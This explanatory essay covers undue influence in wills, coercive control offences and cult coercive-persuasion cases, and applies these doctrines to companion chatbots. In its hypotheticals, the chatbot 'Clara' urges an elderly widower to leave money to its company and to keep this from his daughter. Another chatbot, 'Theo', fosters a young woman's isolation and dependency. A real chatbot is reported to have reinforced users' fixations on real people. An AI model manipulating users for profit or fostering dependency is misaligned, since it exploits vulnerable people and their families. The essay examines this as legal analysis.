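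To find out what difference these laws made, Horton and Weisbord collected 6,817 probate and trust matters by hand. The cases came from Alameda and San Francisco counties, according to Tom Simmons's Jotwell review of the study. Undue influence was an issue in 175 of them, and challengers invoked at least one of the new laws in 100. The parties settled 121 of the 175 cases. California courts have to approve most such settlements, so the researchers could read the terms of 57. For each, they calculated a success rate by dividing what the challenger received by what a win at trial would have brought.

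They found that challengers who used the new laws had an average success rate of 51.9%, compared with 31.5% for those who relied only on the older doctrine. Members of the testator's family did no better than other challengers. They also concluded that the civil claim for elder abuse causes procedural problems. Challengers often file it alongside a probate petition about the same events, which duplicates work, risks inconsistent rulings and gives both sides room for tactical manoeuvres.

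Only nine cases reached a verdict. Judges sitting without a jury decided eight, all in favour of the alleged influencer, and the challenger won the ninth. Nobody in the data recovered the new remedies, so any effect those remedies had came through bargaining. Simmons may be right to conclude that the new laws are working, but the gap in success rates does not establish it. Challengers with strong evidence may be more willing to allege bad faith, and they would have settled for more anyway.

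### Whether to abolish or trim the doctrine

*Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished* (Spivack, 2010) opens with a case that seems to support the doctrine. In 1988 Roger Jacobs befriended Rose Lakatosh, an elderly Pennsylvania woman estranged from most of her family, and was soon visiting her every day. At his suggestion she gave him power of attorney. She also made a will, drafted by his second cousin, that left him all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. Jacobs used the power of attorney to transfer more than $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend, while Lakatosh ended up living in squalor. After her death, a court refused to enforce the will.

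Spivack replies that the doctrine did not help Lakatosh while Jacobs was taking her money, and that it then benefited relatives who had left her alone. Lakatosh had called Jacobs an "angel of mercy", and he had kept her company for a time. Other legal grounds could have defeated the will anyway.

Chancery judges used to decide each case on its own facts, without binding later courts. The ordinary law courts then turned this approach into a general rule, and Spivack thinks it was unsuited to that use. Spivack argues that the rule is so vague that judges and juries can use it to defeat wills they find strange, especially those that favour people outside the family. The argument is also that the rule assumes a purely free choice, which does not exist because people make decisions within relationships. Even a man who hands his watch to a mugger has chosen to save his life. Spivack would let legislatures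 guarantee relatives a share of the estate if lawmakers think families deserve one, and would protect older people through criminal enforcement and stricter requirements for making a will.

In *Undoing Undue Influence*, Boyle (2023) proposes keeping the doctrine but dropping the vulnerability element. The proposal concerns contracts, where Boyle argues that examining the influenced person's state of mind has let judges' subjective views affect their decisions.

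The California data are most relevant to Spivack's charge of family bias, since relatives did no better than anyone else. But most of the outcomes were settlements, and nine verdicts are too few to show how judges and juries treat unconventional wills. The data also come from two counties around San Francisco, which may be more accepting of unconventional relationships than other places. Nor can success rates settle the argument about free choice. Spivack's complaint that help comes too late is somewhat weaker in California, where a claim for elder abuse can be brought before the older person dies. Quinn and Heisler note that the 2010 study also recommended a screening tool for adult protective services staff, who often see undue influence before other professionals do.

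They also don't answer Boyle, because the study mainly compares kinds of claim and kinds of challenger, not more and less vulnerable victims. *Rea* gives Boyle some support. Anna said that she wanted Rita to know exactly what she was doing. The trial judge took this as a sign that Anna was "in thrall" to her daughter, but Newey thought it could just as well be gratitude. Even so, dropping vulnerability altogether would go too far for wills. Hannen's dying testator gives in to talk that a healthy person would ignore, and a court that disregarded the illness would not recognise that talk as coercion.

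### A companion chatbot and a changed will

Suppose Arthur, an 81-year-old widower in Oakland, California, has talked every night for nine months to Clara, a companion chatbot that costs him $20 a month. His will leaves everything to his daughter. When he complains that she rarely visits, Clara replies that some people only call when they want something. He asks how he could ever repay Clara, and the chatbot suggests leaving something to the company that runs it. It adds that there is no need to upset his daughter by mentioning this. A month later he signs a new will that gives the company $300,000 of his $400,000 estate. He dies the next year, and his daughter contests the will.

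Arthur's vulnerability is the easiest factor to establish. He was old, bereaved and often alone, and the company had stored conversations in which he talked about this. Even if no employee ever read them, his daughter could argue that the company should have known he was vulnerable. Dependency is harder to establish, because nightly conversations do not prove that he would have found it hard to stop.

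It is doubtful that Clara had apparent authority, because it was not a relative, carer or lawyer, and Arthur treated it as a friend. But the statute's list of such roles is open-ended, and the case would be stronger if he had also relied on Clara for medical or legal answers.

The evidence on tactics is mixed. Clara used affection, but a companion chatbot is affectionate towards nearly everyone, so her affection does little to explain why Arthur changed his will. There was no haste. One sour remark about his daughter falls far short of controlling whom he saw, although nine months of such remarks might come closer. The strongest evidence of undue influence is that Clara proposed the gift and recommended secrecy. If Arthur had proposed it and Clara had only agreed, as a sycophantic model might, it would be hard to call the exchange persuasion.

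The result looks unfair because Arthur abandoned his earlier intentions and left $300,000 in return for a service he had already paid for. However, he lost nothing during his lifetime, and an unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. His daughter would have an arguable claim in California if she could show that Clara's messages overcame his free will. In England she would probably lose, because fondness explains the will at least as well as coercion does.

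Arthur's daughter might have better evidence than Anna Rea's sons did, since the chat records would show what Clara wrote. Cozen O'Connor's *A Caution About Using AI Tools During Estate Planning* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge ruled that documents a client had created with a public AI tool were not confidential communications with a lawyer. The firm warns that such material could become evidence in disputes over wills. Peters (2026), in *Generated Wills and Responsible AI Use in Estate Law*, proposes that any will written wholly with AI should include the prompt that produced it. The prompt would not help Arthur's daughter much, because the influence lay in the months of conversation before it.

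If Clara had instead suggested a donkey sanctuary with no connection to the company, the first three factors would stay much the same, because the statutory definition does not require the influencer to gain. The result would look less unfair, because people often leave money to charity, although Arthur would still have departed from his earlier will. His daughter could no longer point to a gift to the party that suggested it, which is an obvious suspicious circumstance. Undue pressure is harder to infer without a motive, such as Rita's need for a home, on which the trial judge in *Rea* had partly relied.

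The company's position would change most. The elder-abuse claim, as the Dolan Law Firm describes it, covers a person or entity that takes, obtains or keeps an older person's property by undue influence, or assists in doing so. The company would have received none of Arthur's estate, and it could not have assisted wrongdoing by the sanctuary, because the sanctuary would have done nothing wrong. If the daughter won her challenge to the will, the sanctuary would lose what Arthur left it, and the company would probably pay nothing.

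## Coercive control in domestic abuse law

In disputes over gifts and wills, courts begin with a transaction and then examine the relationship behind it. In coercive control cases, they judge how one person treated another over months or years, and the victim may have signed nothing and given nothing away.

### Abuse as a loss of liberty

The idea comes largely from the American sociologist Evan Stark, who set it out in his 2007 book *Coercive Control*. Stark thought many abusive men had more in common with kidnappers than with men who get into fights. Such a man may hit his partner, often without injuring her badly, but he also takes her wages, checks where she has been and makes rules about how she dresses and cooks. If she obeys, he may not hit her for months, but she is no freer, and Stark saw her loss of freedom as the main harm.

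Criminal law mostly missed coercive control because it dealt with separate incidents, such as an assault on a particular date. A slap might bring a fine, but ordering a wife to be home by six was not a crime. Adding the incidents together doesn't solve the problem, because the effect of each one depends on the history. A raised eyebrow at a dinner party can terrify a woman who remembers what followed the last one, even though it means nothing to the other guests. England made harassment through repeated conduct an offence in 1997, but the Court of Appeal was reluctant to apply it to couples who were still together.

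Women who killed their abusers faced a similar difficulty. In 2011 a jury convicted Sally Challen of murdering her husband, who had abused her emotionally for more than 40 years. Defences to murder then typically depended on evidence of physical violence, according to *Evolution of a concept*, a history of the law by Resolution, an association of family lawyers. In 2019 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because of new psychiatric evidence that her husband's control had worsened her mental disorders, and prosecutors accepted a plea of manslaughter.

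English legislation only partly follows Stark's theory, in which violence, threats and control of money are all means of domination. The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 lists controlling or coercive behaviour as one of five kinds of abuse, alongside physical abuse. At a UK Parliament hearing in 2026, a committee member suggested to the minister that this list fails to capture a concept that connects the other kinds.

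### What section 76 requires

England and Wales became the first jurisdiction to make coercive control a crime, as the legal scholar Cassandra Wiener notes in a foreword for NWJC (2025), a coalition of women's justice charities. To convict someone under section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, a court must find four things:

1. The defendant repeatedly or continuously behaved towards the victim in a controlling or coercive way.
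2. The two were "personally connected" at the time.
3. The behaviour had a serious effect on the victim.
4. The defendant knew, or ought to have known, that it would.

The section does not define controlling or coercive behaviour. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) describes controlling behaviour as acts "designed to make a person subordinate and/or dependent", for example by isolating them from support, exploiting their resources or regulating their everyday life. It defines coercive behaviour as assaults, threats, humiliation or other abuse used to harm, punish or frighten the victim.

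People are personally connected if they are or have been married, engaged, in a civil partnership or "in an intimate personal relationship with each other". Relatives and people who have shared parental responsibility for a child also qualify. Section 76 originally covered relatives and former partners only if they lived together, but Parliament removed this condition with effect from April 2023. The offence still does not cover a sect leader who controls a follower unless the two are also partners or relatives.

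Behaviour has a serious effect if it makes the victim fear violence on at least two occasions, or causes them serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their usual day-to-day activities. The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant wanted this effect, only that a reasonable person with the same information would have known the behaviour would cause it. Defendants who did not make the victim fear violence have a defence if they believed they were acting in the victim's best interests and their behaviour was reasonable. This could protect a man who takes charge of his wife's money because dementia has left her unable to manage it.

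### Scotland, New South Wales and California

The Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018 writes dependency and isolation into the offence itself. Behaviour counts as abusive if it is violent, threatening or intimidating, or if its purpose or likely result is one of five "relevant effects":

- making the victim dependent on, or subordinate to, the abuser
- isolating the victim from friends, relatives or other support
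- controlling, regulating or monitoring the victim's daily activities
- restricting the victim's freedom of action
- frightening, humiliating, degrading or punishing the victim

The Scottish offence requires behaviour on at least two occasions, which can consist of words, deliberate silence or acts carried out through a third party. The prosecution must also prove that a reasonable person would think physical or psychological harm likely, and that the accused intended such harm or was reckless about it. It need not prove that any harm occurred. A Scottish court could therefore convict a man whose partner never felt alarmed or distressed, whereas an English court could convict him under section 76 only if she had feared violence.

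New South Wales, in Australia, requires more proof of the abuser's state of mind. Criminal Defence Lawyers' *What is coercive control* quotes the state's attorney general, Mark Speakman, who introduced the offence as a response to "a systematic attack on liberty", language that resembles Stark's. Since 1 July 2024 it has been a crime there to abuse a current or former intimate partner through a course of conduct intended to coerce or control them, according to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Abusive behaviour towards intimate partners*. The prosecution must prove that intent, and recklessness is not enough. This protects partners who are only thoughtless or overprotective, but it also gives the defence another argument, since a controlling man may sincerely believe he is looking after his girlfriend.

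Section 6320 of California's Family Code defines coercive control as a pattern of behaviour that, "in purpose or effect", unreasonably interferes with a person's liberty and free will. The definition covers behaviour carried out through other people, internet-connected devices or other electronic technologies. A judge who finds coercive control can issue a restraining order, and breaking the order is a misdemeanour. *Coercive Control Legislation*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that survivors should also be able to sue under tort law.

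| Law | Relationships covered | State of mind | Effect on the victim | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Partners, former partners, relatives, co-parents | Knew or ought to have known of the effect | Serious effect must occur | Up to 5 years in prison |
| Scotland | Partners and former partners | Intended harm or was reckless | Harm must be likely | Up to 14 years in prison |
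| New South Wales | Partners and former partners | Intended to coerce or control | Fear of violence or serious disruption of daily life must be likely | Up to 7 years in prison |
| California | Partners, former partners, close relatives, household members | No intention needed | Unreasonable interference with free will and liberty | Restraining order |

### Recorded offences, charges and convictions

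Police in England and Wales recorded 56,123 offences of coercive control in the year to March 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Resolution puts the figure for 2024 at 45,310. ONS suggests that the police have become better at recognising the offence, so the rise does not show that coercive control is becoming more common. The ONS crime survey cannot show whether it is, because the survey questions do not match the legal definition.

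Far fewer cases reach a court than the police record. The Crown Prosecution Service counted 4,955 charges in 2024, up from 198 in 2016, and 3,149 in the first half of 2025 (CPS's *Rise in coercive control charges marks a decade of progress*). The 2024 figure is about one charge for every nine offences the police recorded, though the two counts come from different systems.

Less information is available on convictions. Resolution reports 235 convictions from 468 charges by 2017, when the offence was new and few officers had training in it. ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026) reports 44,688 convictions from 61,104 prosecutions for domestic abuse of every kind in the year to March 2026, a rate of 73.1%. Most of those prosecutions were for offences other than coercive control, so the rate for coercive control could be quite different.

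### Vagueness, proof and overreach

Critics complain that it is unclear where these laws begin to apply. The Daily Journal's *Coercive control in domestic violence restraining orders* calls California's definition so broad that the statute has to add examples. Couples often interfere with each other's freedom and normally depend on each other, so a list of effects like Scotland's narrows the question without answering it. Section 76 answers it better by requiring a serious effect, which excludes most ordinary unkindness. California can use a looser definition because a judge there is deciding whether to keep two people apart, and nobody goes to prison unless they break the order.

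Coercive control is also hard to prove, because it happens at home, each act may look trivial, and victims often do not recognise it. The CPS describes a woman, whom it calls Sophia, whose abuser cut her off from her family, tracked her and threatened suicide when she tried to leave. She thought she was being "overly dramatic" until she saw the charges against him. Many victims also withdraw. Of the 16,416 domestic abuse prosecutions that ended without a conviction in the year to March 2026, 7,599 failed for reasons connected with the victim, such as retracting a statement or not coming to court, compared with 2,490 that ended in acquittal. Prosecutors say they can build a case from text messages and social media posts, which may be available even if the victim will not testify.

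The objection about overreach comes partly from women's groups. Women Against Rape's *Evidence* to a House of Lords committee says that the police are arresting more and more women in place of their violent partners, even when the woman made the first report. Megan, a survivor quoted by NWJC, said that when she faced charges the authorities "were just doing his job for him". In principle, a law about patterns of behaviour should reduce such mistakes, because an officer who looks at the whole relationship is more likely to see who controls whom. According to written evidence to the UK Parliament, the Scottish Act aimed to encourage this shift away from single incidents. But the law cannot make an officer look beyond the latest argument, so the objection is stronger against how the police enforce these offences than against the idea behind them.

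### Chatbots that control and chatbots that help an abuser

*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, separates abuse that a chatbot starts from abuse that a person commits with a chatbot's help. In a US case of the second kind, a stalker built chatbots that impersonated a former friend, using details such as her husband's workplace. One of the chatbots invited men to her house, and strangers began to pull into her driveway.

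A husband who uses a chatbot to monitor or threaten his wife can be guilty under section 76, just as he could if he used a tracking app, because he is the one controlling her. The law is harder to apply to a companion chatbot that controls the person talking to it, since no human chose that victim or wrote those messages.

A user who may be under a chatbot's influence can also harm someone else. McGlynn and colleagues cite an investigation by the news site Futurism that identified at least ten cases in which chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, reinforced a user's fixation on a real person. The chatbot may have had a strong influence over the user, but the law would deal separately with his harassment of that person.

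### A companion chatbot under section 76

Priya, a hypothetical 26-year-old in Leeds, has spent a year with Theo, a companion chatbot she calls her boyfriend. Theo says it hurts when she logs off, asks why she bothers with friends who never listen, and praises her for staying in. She stops seeing her friends, sleeps badly and begins to miss work. Theo cannot commit a crime, because software is not a legal person, so any defendant would have to be the company behind it or someone who works there.

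McGlynn and colleagues think the conduct element fits this kind of case "quite neatly". They point to chatbots that shower new users with affection, encourage them to withdraw from family and friends, and make them feel guilty for ending a conversation. Human abusers do the same things, and the CPS lists making someone feel guilty for seeing family among the small acts that can add up to a crime.

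The comparison holds for repetition and isolation but is weaker for control. A woman whose partner sulks when she goes out may also fear what he will do when she gets home. He may hold the bank card or threaten to take the children. Theo can do none of this, and Priya can delete the app. Deleting it may be very hard if she depends on it, but dependency is different from fear of punishment. On the ONS definitions, Theo's messages could be controlling behaviour but would rarely be coercive. The company could dispute even "controlling" by saying that it designed Theo to keep customers, not to make anyone subordinate. The prosecution would answer that a product can keep customers by making them dependent.

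Stark's account of gender is also difficult to apply to companion apps. His theory explains how men dominate women, and Wiener writes that men almost always commit coercive control against women. McGlynn and colleagues report that most users of companion apps are men and that chatbots presenting as female often harass them sexually. They argue that the harm is still gendered, because designers build the characters around an image of women as attentive and always available. This is a fair criticism of the products, but it doesn't show that the male user is in the position of the women Stark described. Section 76 itself applies regardless of the sex of the people involved.

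McGlynn and colleagues also find a good fit with the effect requirement. They say that chatbots have caused isolation, anxiety, depression and changes in how someone socialises, all of which government guidance lists as examples of a serious effect. Their evidence is more limited than that suggests. They searched more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls. Nine of the 12 relied on data from 2023 or earlier, and few were peer-reviewed. In a case like Priya's, the prosecution would also have to show that Theo caused her isolation, but she might have turned to Theo because she was already lonely.

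Section 76 requires alarm or distress as well as disruption, unless the victim feared violence. Priya's lost sleep and missed work help the prosecution only if Theo's conduct seriously distressed her. If she were delighted with Theo and gave up her friends without regret, she might be more dependent than before, but the effect element would not be met. Scottish law would let the court consider her dependency and isolation directly, but the prosecution would still need to prove that psychological harm was likely.

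What the company ought to have known depends on the phrase "in possession of the same information". An abusive husband knows what he saw and heard at home. The company may store every message Priya sent, including those describing her panic and telling Theo she had stopped going out. If a court treats stored messages as information the company possesses, the knowledge element could be easier to prove than in many human cases. If the court requires someone at the company to have read them, the element will usually fail. Knowing that the product harms some users would not be enough, because section 76 concerns the effect on this particular victim.

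### Whether the connection could run to the company

McGlynn and colleagues consider the requirement of a personal connection the obstacle to applying coercive control law to chatbots. The only category that might cover a chatbot and its user is an "intimate personal relationship". They think a court is unlikely to call the relationship personal or intimate, and that doing so may be inappropriate.

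McGlynn and colleagues' reading seems right as far as the chatbot is concerned. Section 76 requires the two people to be in an intimate personal relationship "with each other", and Theo is neither a person nor capable of being the defendant. Priya would disagree, because she tells Theo things she tells nobody else, and Parliament did not define "intimate personal relationship". But courts normally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

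The company is a legal person, which removes one of these problems. The human rights barrister Susie Alegre has described the boom in companion AI as closer to "corporate coercive control" than to a cure for loneliness (Alegre (2024), in *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection*). On that view, the company uses Theo to reach Priya. It wrote the character, stores her secrets and takes her money, so it gains the kind of knowledge and access that an abusive partner gets through intimacy. If Parliament requires a personal connection because closeness gives one person power over another, there is some reason for that requirement to cover the company.

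The argument still fails on the wording of the offence. Priya's feelings are for Theo, and she may not even know the company's name. She is the company's customer, and nobody would ordinarily call that relationship intimate. The change that took effect in 2023 does not help her, because Parliament relaxed the rule about living together but still limited the offence to partners, relatives and co-parents. A court would have to create a new category to include a software supplier. The answer might differ if an employee secretly wrote Theo's messages, because Priya could then argue that she had a relationship with that person, though one based on deception. Even if a court accepted a connection with the company, the prosecution would also have to satisfy the separate rules on when a company can commit a crime.

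Priya would have similar difficulty in the other jurisdictions. Scotland and New South Wales also limit their offences to intimate partners, and New South Wales would require proof that the company meant to coerce or control her. California's phrase "in purpose or effect" suits software better than any of the criminal definitions, because a judge could find coercive control without deciding what a chatbot or its maker intended. But a judge can make the order only against someone in a listed domestic relationship with the applicant, so Priya would again need to show that she had such a relationship with the company.

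Harassment law has no such requirement. The Court of Appeal has held that British Gas could be liable for repeated threatening letters to a former customer, apparently sent because of a computer fault. McGlynn and colleagues see this as a possible precedent for chatbots, although a claimant would still have to show that the company knew or ought to have known that the conduct amounted to harassment. Unwanted sexual messages fit a harassment claim better than Theo's affection, which Priya welcomed.

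McGlynn and colleagues instead propose an offence of dangerous deployment, committed by a company or person who releases a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. They compare it with dangerous driving and selling unsafe food. Prosecutors would not need to prove an intimate relationship or an intent to control anyone. They would still have to establish what makes a chatbot dangerous, which for a product like Theo would depend on how much dependency and isolation the law permits.

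## Coercive persuasion in cult cases

The coercive control offences seldom reach sect leaders. In the United States, former members who allege coercive persuasion, often called brainwashing, have instead sued religious groups for ordinary civil wrongs such as fraud. In the leading case, *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Supreme Court of California considered how the Reverend Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church had recruited two young people without identifying itself.

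### How the Church recruited David Molko and Tracy Leal

David Molko was 27 and had recently passed the Pennsylvania bar exam when two men approached him at a San Francisco bus stop in January 1979. They said they lived in an "international community" of socially conscious people and invited him to dinner. When he asked whether they had a religious connection, they said no. At dinner, members kept him apart from the other guests and talked to him constantly. They showed slides of their "farm" at Boonville, a few hours to the north, and urged him to leave for it within minutes. He said he would rather think about it, but they pressed him until he agreed.

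At Boonville, exercise, lectures and group discussions filled each day, and the lecturers repeated the same two days of material word for word. A member went everywhere with Molko, even to the bathroom. On the second day he asked again whether the group was religious, and a member again said no. When he said he wanted to go back to the city, his recruiters told him he was free to take a bus at three in the morning but strongly urged him to stay.

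On the twelfth day a member told him that he was with the Unification Church. She explained that people who had heard bad stories about it would not listen if they knew its name. He was angry and confused, but he stayed. Over the following weeks the Church taught him that his parents were agents of Satan. When they flew in from Florida, he saw them for only a few hours, always with members present. In April two leaders told him the Church desperately needed money for taxes, and he gave it $6,000.

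Tracy Leal was a 19-year-old student changing buses in San Francisco when recruiters met her in June. She told them she did not want to get involved with a religious group. Members twice denied that they were "Moonies", and she learned that they were only after 22 days. She later sold flowers on the streets of Los Angeles from seven in the morning until midnight on 19 days out of 20.

Their parents hired "deprogrammers", who abducted each of them from a public street and talked them out of their new faith. The two converts then sued the Church.

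### Why the deception mattered

Molko and Leal's fraud claim depended on whether they had reasonably relied on a lie. The Church conceded, for the sake of argument, that its members had deliberately lied about who they were. It argued that Molko and Leal both knew the truth by the time they formally joined, so they had not joined because of the lie. Molko and Leal answered that by then the programme had left them unable to refuse. Two experts on coercive persuasion, the psychologist Margaret Singer and the psychiatrist Samuel Benson, supported them.

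The lower courts dismissed every claim without a trial. The Supreme Court of California voted six to one to revive the claims for fraud, for intentionally causing emotional distress and for the return of Molko's $6,000. Some authorities thought brainwashing was real and effective, while others thought it did not exist or required physical force. The majority held that this disagreement left a question of fact for a jury, and did not itself find that the Church had brainwashed anyone.

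The harder question was religious freedom. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects religious belief absolutely, so no court may ask whether Moon's teachings are true. But a state may regulate religious conduct if it has a strong enough reason. The majority decided that the lawsuit attacked conduct, which was hiding the Church's name to bring outsiders into a highly structured environment. If held liable, the Church would lose some converts, but it could still worship, preach and raise money. The majority weighed this burden against the risks to recruits' mental health and to their families.

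The majority also had to check that no measure less burdensome to religion would work. It considered making brainwashing a crime, letting relatives deprogram people by force, and requiring recruiters to obtain informed consent. It concluded that each would burden religion more than allowing injured people to sue for fraud.

Much of this reasoning depends on a comparison with monasteries. Novices also accept isolation, long hours and strict obedience, but they know what kind of life they are entering. The court objected to putting people through such a process without their knowledge or consent. It added that a political or social organisation that did the same would also be liable.

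Leal's false imprisonment claim, which did not depend on deception, failed. She argued that the Church had imprisoned her, since she came to believe that her family would be damned if she left. She admitted that nobody had restrained or threatened her physically, and the court held that warnings of divine punishment are protected religious speech.

The majority treated Molko's claim for his $6,000 as an extension of the fraud claim. He said the Church had deceived him into a process that gave it undue influence over him, and had then used that influence to get the money. Miss Allcard, by contrast, had raised a presumption of undue influence without alleging that anyone lied to her. Molko asked the California court to presume undue influence in gifts to religious advisers, as courts in Nebraska and Rhode Island already did, but the majority did not need to decide the point.

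### The dissent

Justice Carl Anderson thought the case should end without a trial. He pointed out that the Church had already conceded the lie, so the remaining dispute was over the alleged brainwashing, which was also what had changed the plaintiffs' lives. But the methods they complained of, such as separation from family, a regulated life, guilt and the fear of damnation, are common in respected religions. He argued that a jury therefore could not decide whether Molko had been coerced or converted without passing judgment on his faith.

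Anderson also thought the evidence showed two people who could still think for themselves. Molko had threatened to smash the face of a member who was following him, and had told others that he doubted Moon was the Messiah. Before he gave the $6,000, a member he trusted told him to do what he thought best. He testified that he "drew the line" and kept back several thousand dollars that he had not told the Church about.

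Anderson's point about causation is strong. The distinction between belief and conduct works well for the lie, but Molko and Leal still needed the brainwashing theory to explain why they joined after learning the truth. His reading of the evidence is less convincing. A man can quarrel with his minders and still find it very hard to leave, and Molko also testified that guilt and fear of evil forces had stopped him from asking for his money back. A court could have assessed the gift by asking who had advised Molko and whether they had a stake in his decision, without asking whether God wanted the money.

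### Robin George and the Hare Krishnas

Robin George knew which group she was joining. She began visiting a Hare Krishna temple near her home in California in the summer of 1974, when she was 14. The temple's president told her that her parents were demons and offered to send her somewhere they would never find her. She left home through her bedroom window that November, at age 15.

Krishna officials flew Robin to New Orleans under another name. After the police found her and her father took her home, her parents chained her by the ankle for several nights to stop her running away. She ran away again within weeks, and officials arranged for her to travel to Canada disguised as a pregnant woman. Throughout, officials told her parents they did not know where she was. One of them drafted a letter in which Robin claimed to be travelling in Mexico with musicians, and had it posted from Mexico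 City. She went home for good about a year after she first left, and her father died the following September.

Robin and her mother, Marcia, sued. A jury awarded them $32.5 million in 1983, and the trial judge cut this to $9.7 million. The appeal court threw out the brainwashing claim in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*. The ruling left Robin $75,000 for her father's death and Marcia $2.9 million for emotional distress and libel.

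California's highest court let that ruling stand between the parties but barred its use as a precedent, according to the newspaper report *Court Lets Stand Ruling Reducing Krishna Penalty*. The US Supreme Court then sent the case back to have the punitive damages reconsidered. In its second opinion, *George v. International Society for Krishna Consciousness of California*, the appeal court ordered a new trial on the amount of those damages but repeated its reasoning on brainwashing.

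Singer had testified that Robin's will "had been overborne" before she left home. She and another expert named a low-carbohydrate vegetarian diet, little sleep and chanting as contributing causes. The judges said that false imprisonment requires physical force or the threat of it, even where the plaintiff alleges brainwashing. Robin admitted that nobody had restrained her and that she had lived in the temples willingly. The judges saw no substantial evidence that the officials had deceived her, and the officials had asked no more of her than of other devotees. They reasoned that awarding damages in those circumstances would penalise religious practices that her family disliked. Her age did not help her claim, because the court presumed that a minor over 14 could consent.

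Marcia George won because the officials had hidden her child and lied to her. In both cases, the defendants were liable for deception. The Georges' lawyer, David Niddrie, complained that the 1989 ruling would let such groups mistreat their own members as long as they did not harm outsiders. He had a point, since the daughter, who had spent a year in the temples, recovered the least. The court reasoned that the lies to her parents wronged them, not her. That reasoning is consistent, but it leaves little protection for a member who joins knowing what the group is.

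### The dispute over the science

The idea of brainwashing came from attempts to explain why some American prisoners in the Korean War seemed to adopt their captors' beliefs. In 1961 Robert Lifton and Edgar Schein published the main scholarly accounts. Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe later applied the theory to religious groups that held nobody captive, and many of their colleagues objected.

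While *Molko* was before the Supreme Court of California in early 1987, the American Psychological Association (APA) and 23 scholars filed a brief against Singer and Benson. They argued that coercive persuasion, as the two experts described it, was not a meaningful scientific concept. They said Singer and Benson had not explained how affection, lectures, group singing and talk about guilt could overpower a person's will, had relied on undocumented data and sources that were not impartial, and had not shown that belonging to the Church had caused the harm they found in former members. They concluded that the theory was a negative value judgment about a religion, presented as science.

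The APA asked to withdraw its name that March. Singer's side later treated the withdrawal as a change of mind, but a 1989 APA memorandum described the reasons as "procedural as opposed to substantive". The APA had earlier appointed Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion, and had decided to wait for her report before taking a position. It then rejected the report for lack of scientific merit. The American Sociological Association also joined a brief against the theory and withdrew in 1989, but it did not reverse its view.

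A federal court in California reviewed this history in *United States v. Fishman* (1990). Steven Fishman faced eleven counts of mail fraud for using deception to obtain settlement money from shareholder lawsuits. He pleaded insanity, arguing in part that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him, and wanted Singer and Ofshe to testify. Under the test that then applied, a scientific theory had to be generally accepted in its field before a jury could hear it.

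Both sides filed statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists, in about equal numbers. Judge Jensen found no general acceptance of the claim that persuasion could overcome free will without force. He compared a mugger with a harmless beggar. Almost everyone hands money to a man with a knife, so nobody doubts that the knife coerces them. Some people give to the beggar and others do not, and an observer cannot tell from this whether the beggar has overcome anyone's will. Jensen wrote that free will is "not susceptible to direct observation or measurement".

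The judge excluded Ofshe's testimony entirely, partly because Ofshe was not a mental health professional. Singer could still testify about whether Fishman had a mental disorder that impaired his understanding, and could repeat what he had told her about Scientology, but she could not use thought reform to explain his state of mind.

Jensen excluded the experts because of disagreement among experts, which the Supreme Court of California had treated as a reason to hold a trial. The two rulings are formally compatible, because Jensen was deciding what a jury could hear, whereas the California judges thought that Molko's and Leal's own statements raised the issue even without Singer's and Benson's evidence. But a plaintiff who reaches trial without an expert has little evidence beyond his own testimony that he could not refuse. *Fishman* did not bind other courts, though several judges have followed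 it. Federal courts now use a broader test, in which general acceptance is only one factor.

A legal standard for AI would have the same problem if it required courts to decide whether a chatbot had overcome a user's free will. The presumption of undue influence largely avoids this problem because a judge can apply it without a theory of what happened in the giver's mind.

### Two checklists

The BITE model, developed by Steven Hassan, an American counsellor and former member of the Unification Church, groups the methods of controlling organisations under behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Under these headings Hassan lists practices such as regulating sleep, withholding information, forbidding critical questions and making people afraid to leave. An assessor looks at how many of these practices a group uses and how severely.

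The main test of the model is Hassan's doctoral research, an online survey of about 1,000 people that he completed in 2020. Answers about the practices tended to be correlated, which suggests that the practices have something in common. But the respondents were volunteers describing their own experiences, and the survey could not show that the practices had removed anyone's ability to choose. The list alone also does not separate a harmful group from a strict one, since a monastery would match several of its items.

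The law professor Alan Scheflin designed his social influence model to help expert witnesses organise their evidence. It covers the influencer's identity, motives and methods, the circumstances, the other person's receptiveness or vulnerability, and the consequences. California's four statutory factors for undue influence cover much of the same ground. The support for Scheflin's model is therefore mostly legal, because courts already find such factors useful. The model has no score or cut-off, so a court cannot use it to determine when influence becomes unlawful. However, a witness who uses it does not have to claim to measure free will.

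Both checklists are more useful for deciding what evidence to collect than for deciding who is liable. A developer could adapt some BITE items to review a chatbot's messages, for example by looking for attempts to make a user afraid to leave.

### Laws in France and Japan

France kept the idea of a captured mind and wrote it into its criminal code in 2001, making it an offence to exploit a person's ignorance or weakness to get them to do something seriously harmful to themselves. The law protects minors, people who are vulnerable through age or illness, and people in a state of psychological or physical "subjection". Subjection must result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques likely to impair judgment.

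In May 2024 the French parliament added a separate offence of putting or keeping someone in a state of subjection, if this seriously damages their health or leads them to seriously harmful acts. The usual maximum is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. It rises to five years and €750,000 in some cases, including when the offender acts through an online service. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the defendant exploited the subjection, but they still have to prove that it existed, and American experts could not agree on how to prove it. The offence also requires pressure and serious harm, which a court can observe more easily.

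Japan took a different approach after a man shot dead the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in July 2022. The gunman blamed the Unification Church for ruining his family through his mother's donations. That December parliament passed a law on how organisations may ask for money. It prohibits six ways of distressing people into giving:

- refusing to leave when the person asks
- stopping the person from leaving
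- taking the person somewhere hard to leave without saying that the purpose is to ask for a donation
- using intimidation to stop the person from consulting someone else
- exploiting a mistaken belief that the fundraiser returns the person's affection, by warning that the relationship will end unless they give
- claiming spiritual knowledge that only a donation can prevent serious harm

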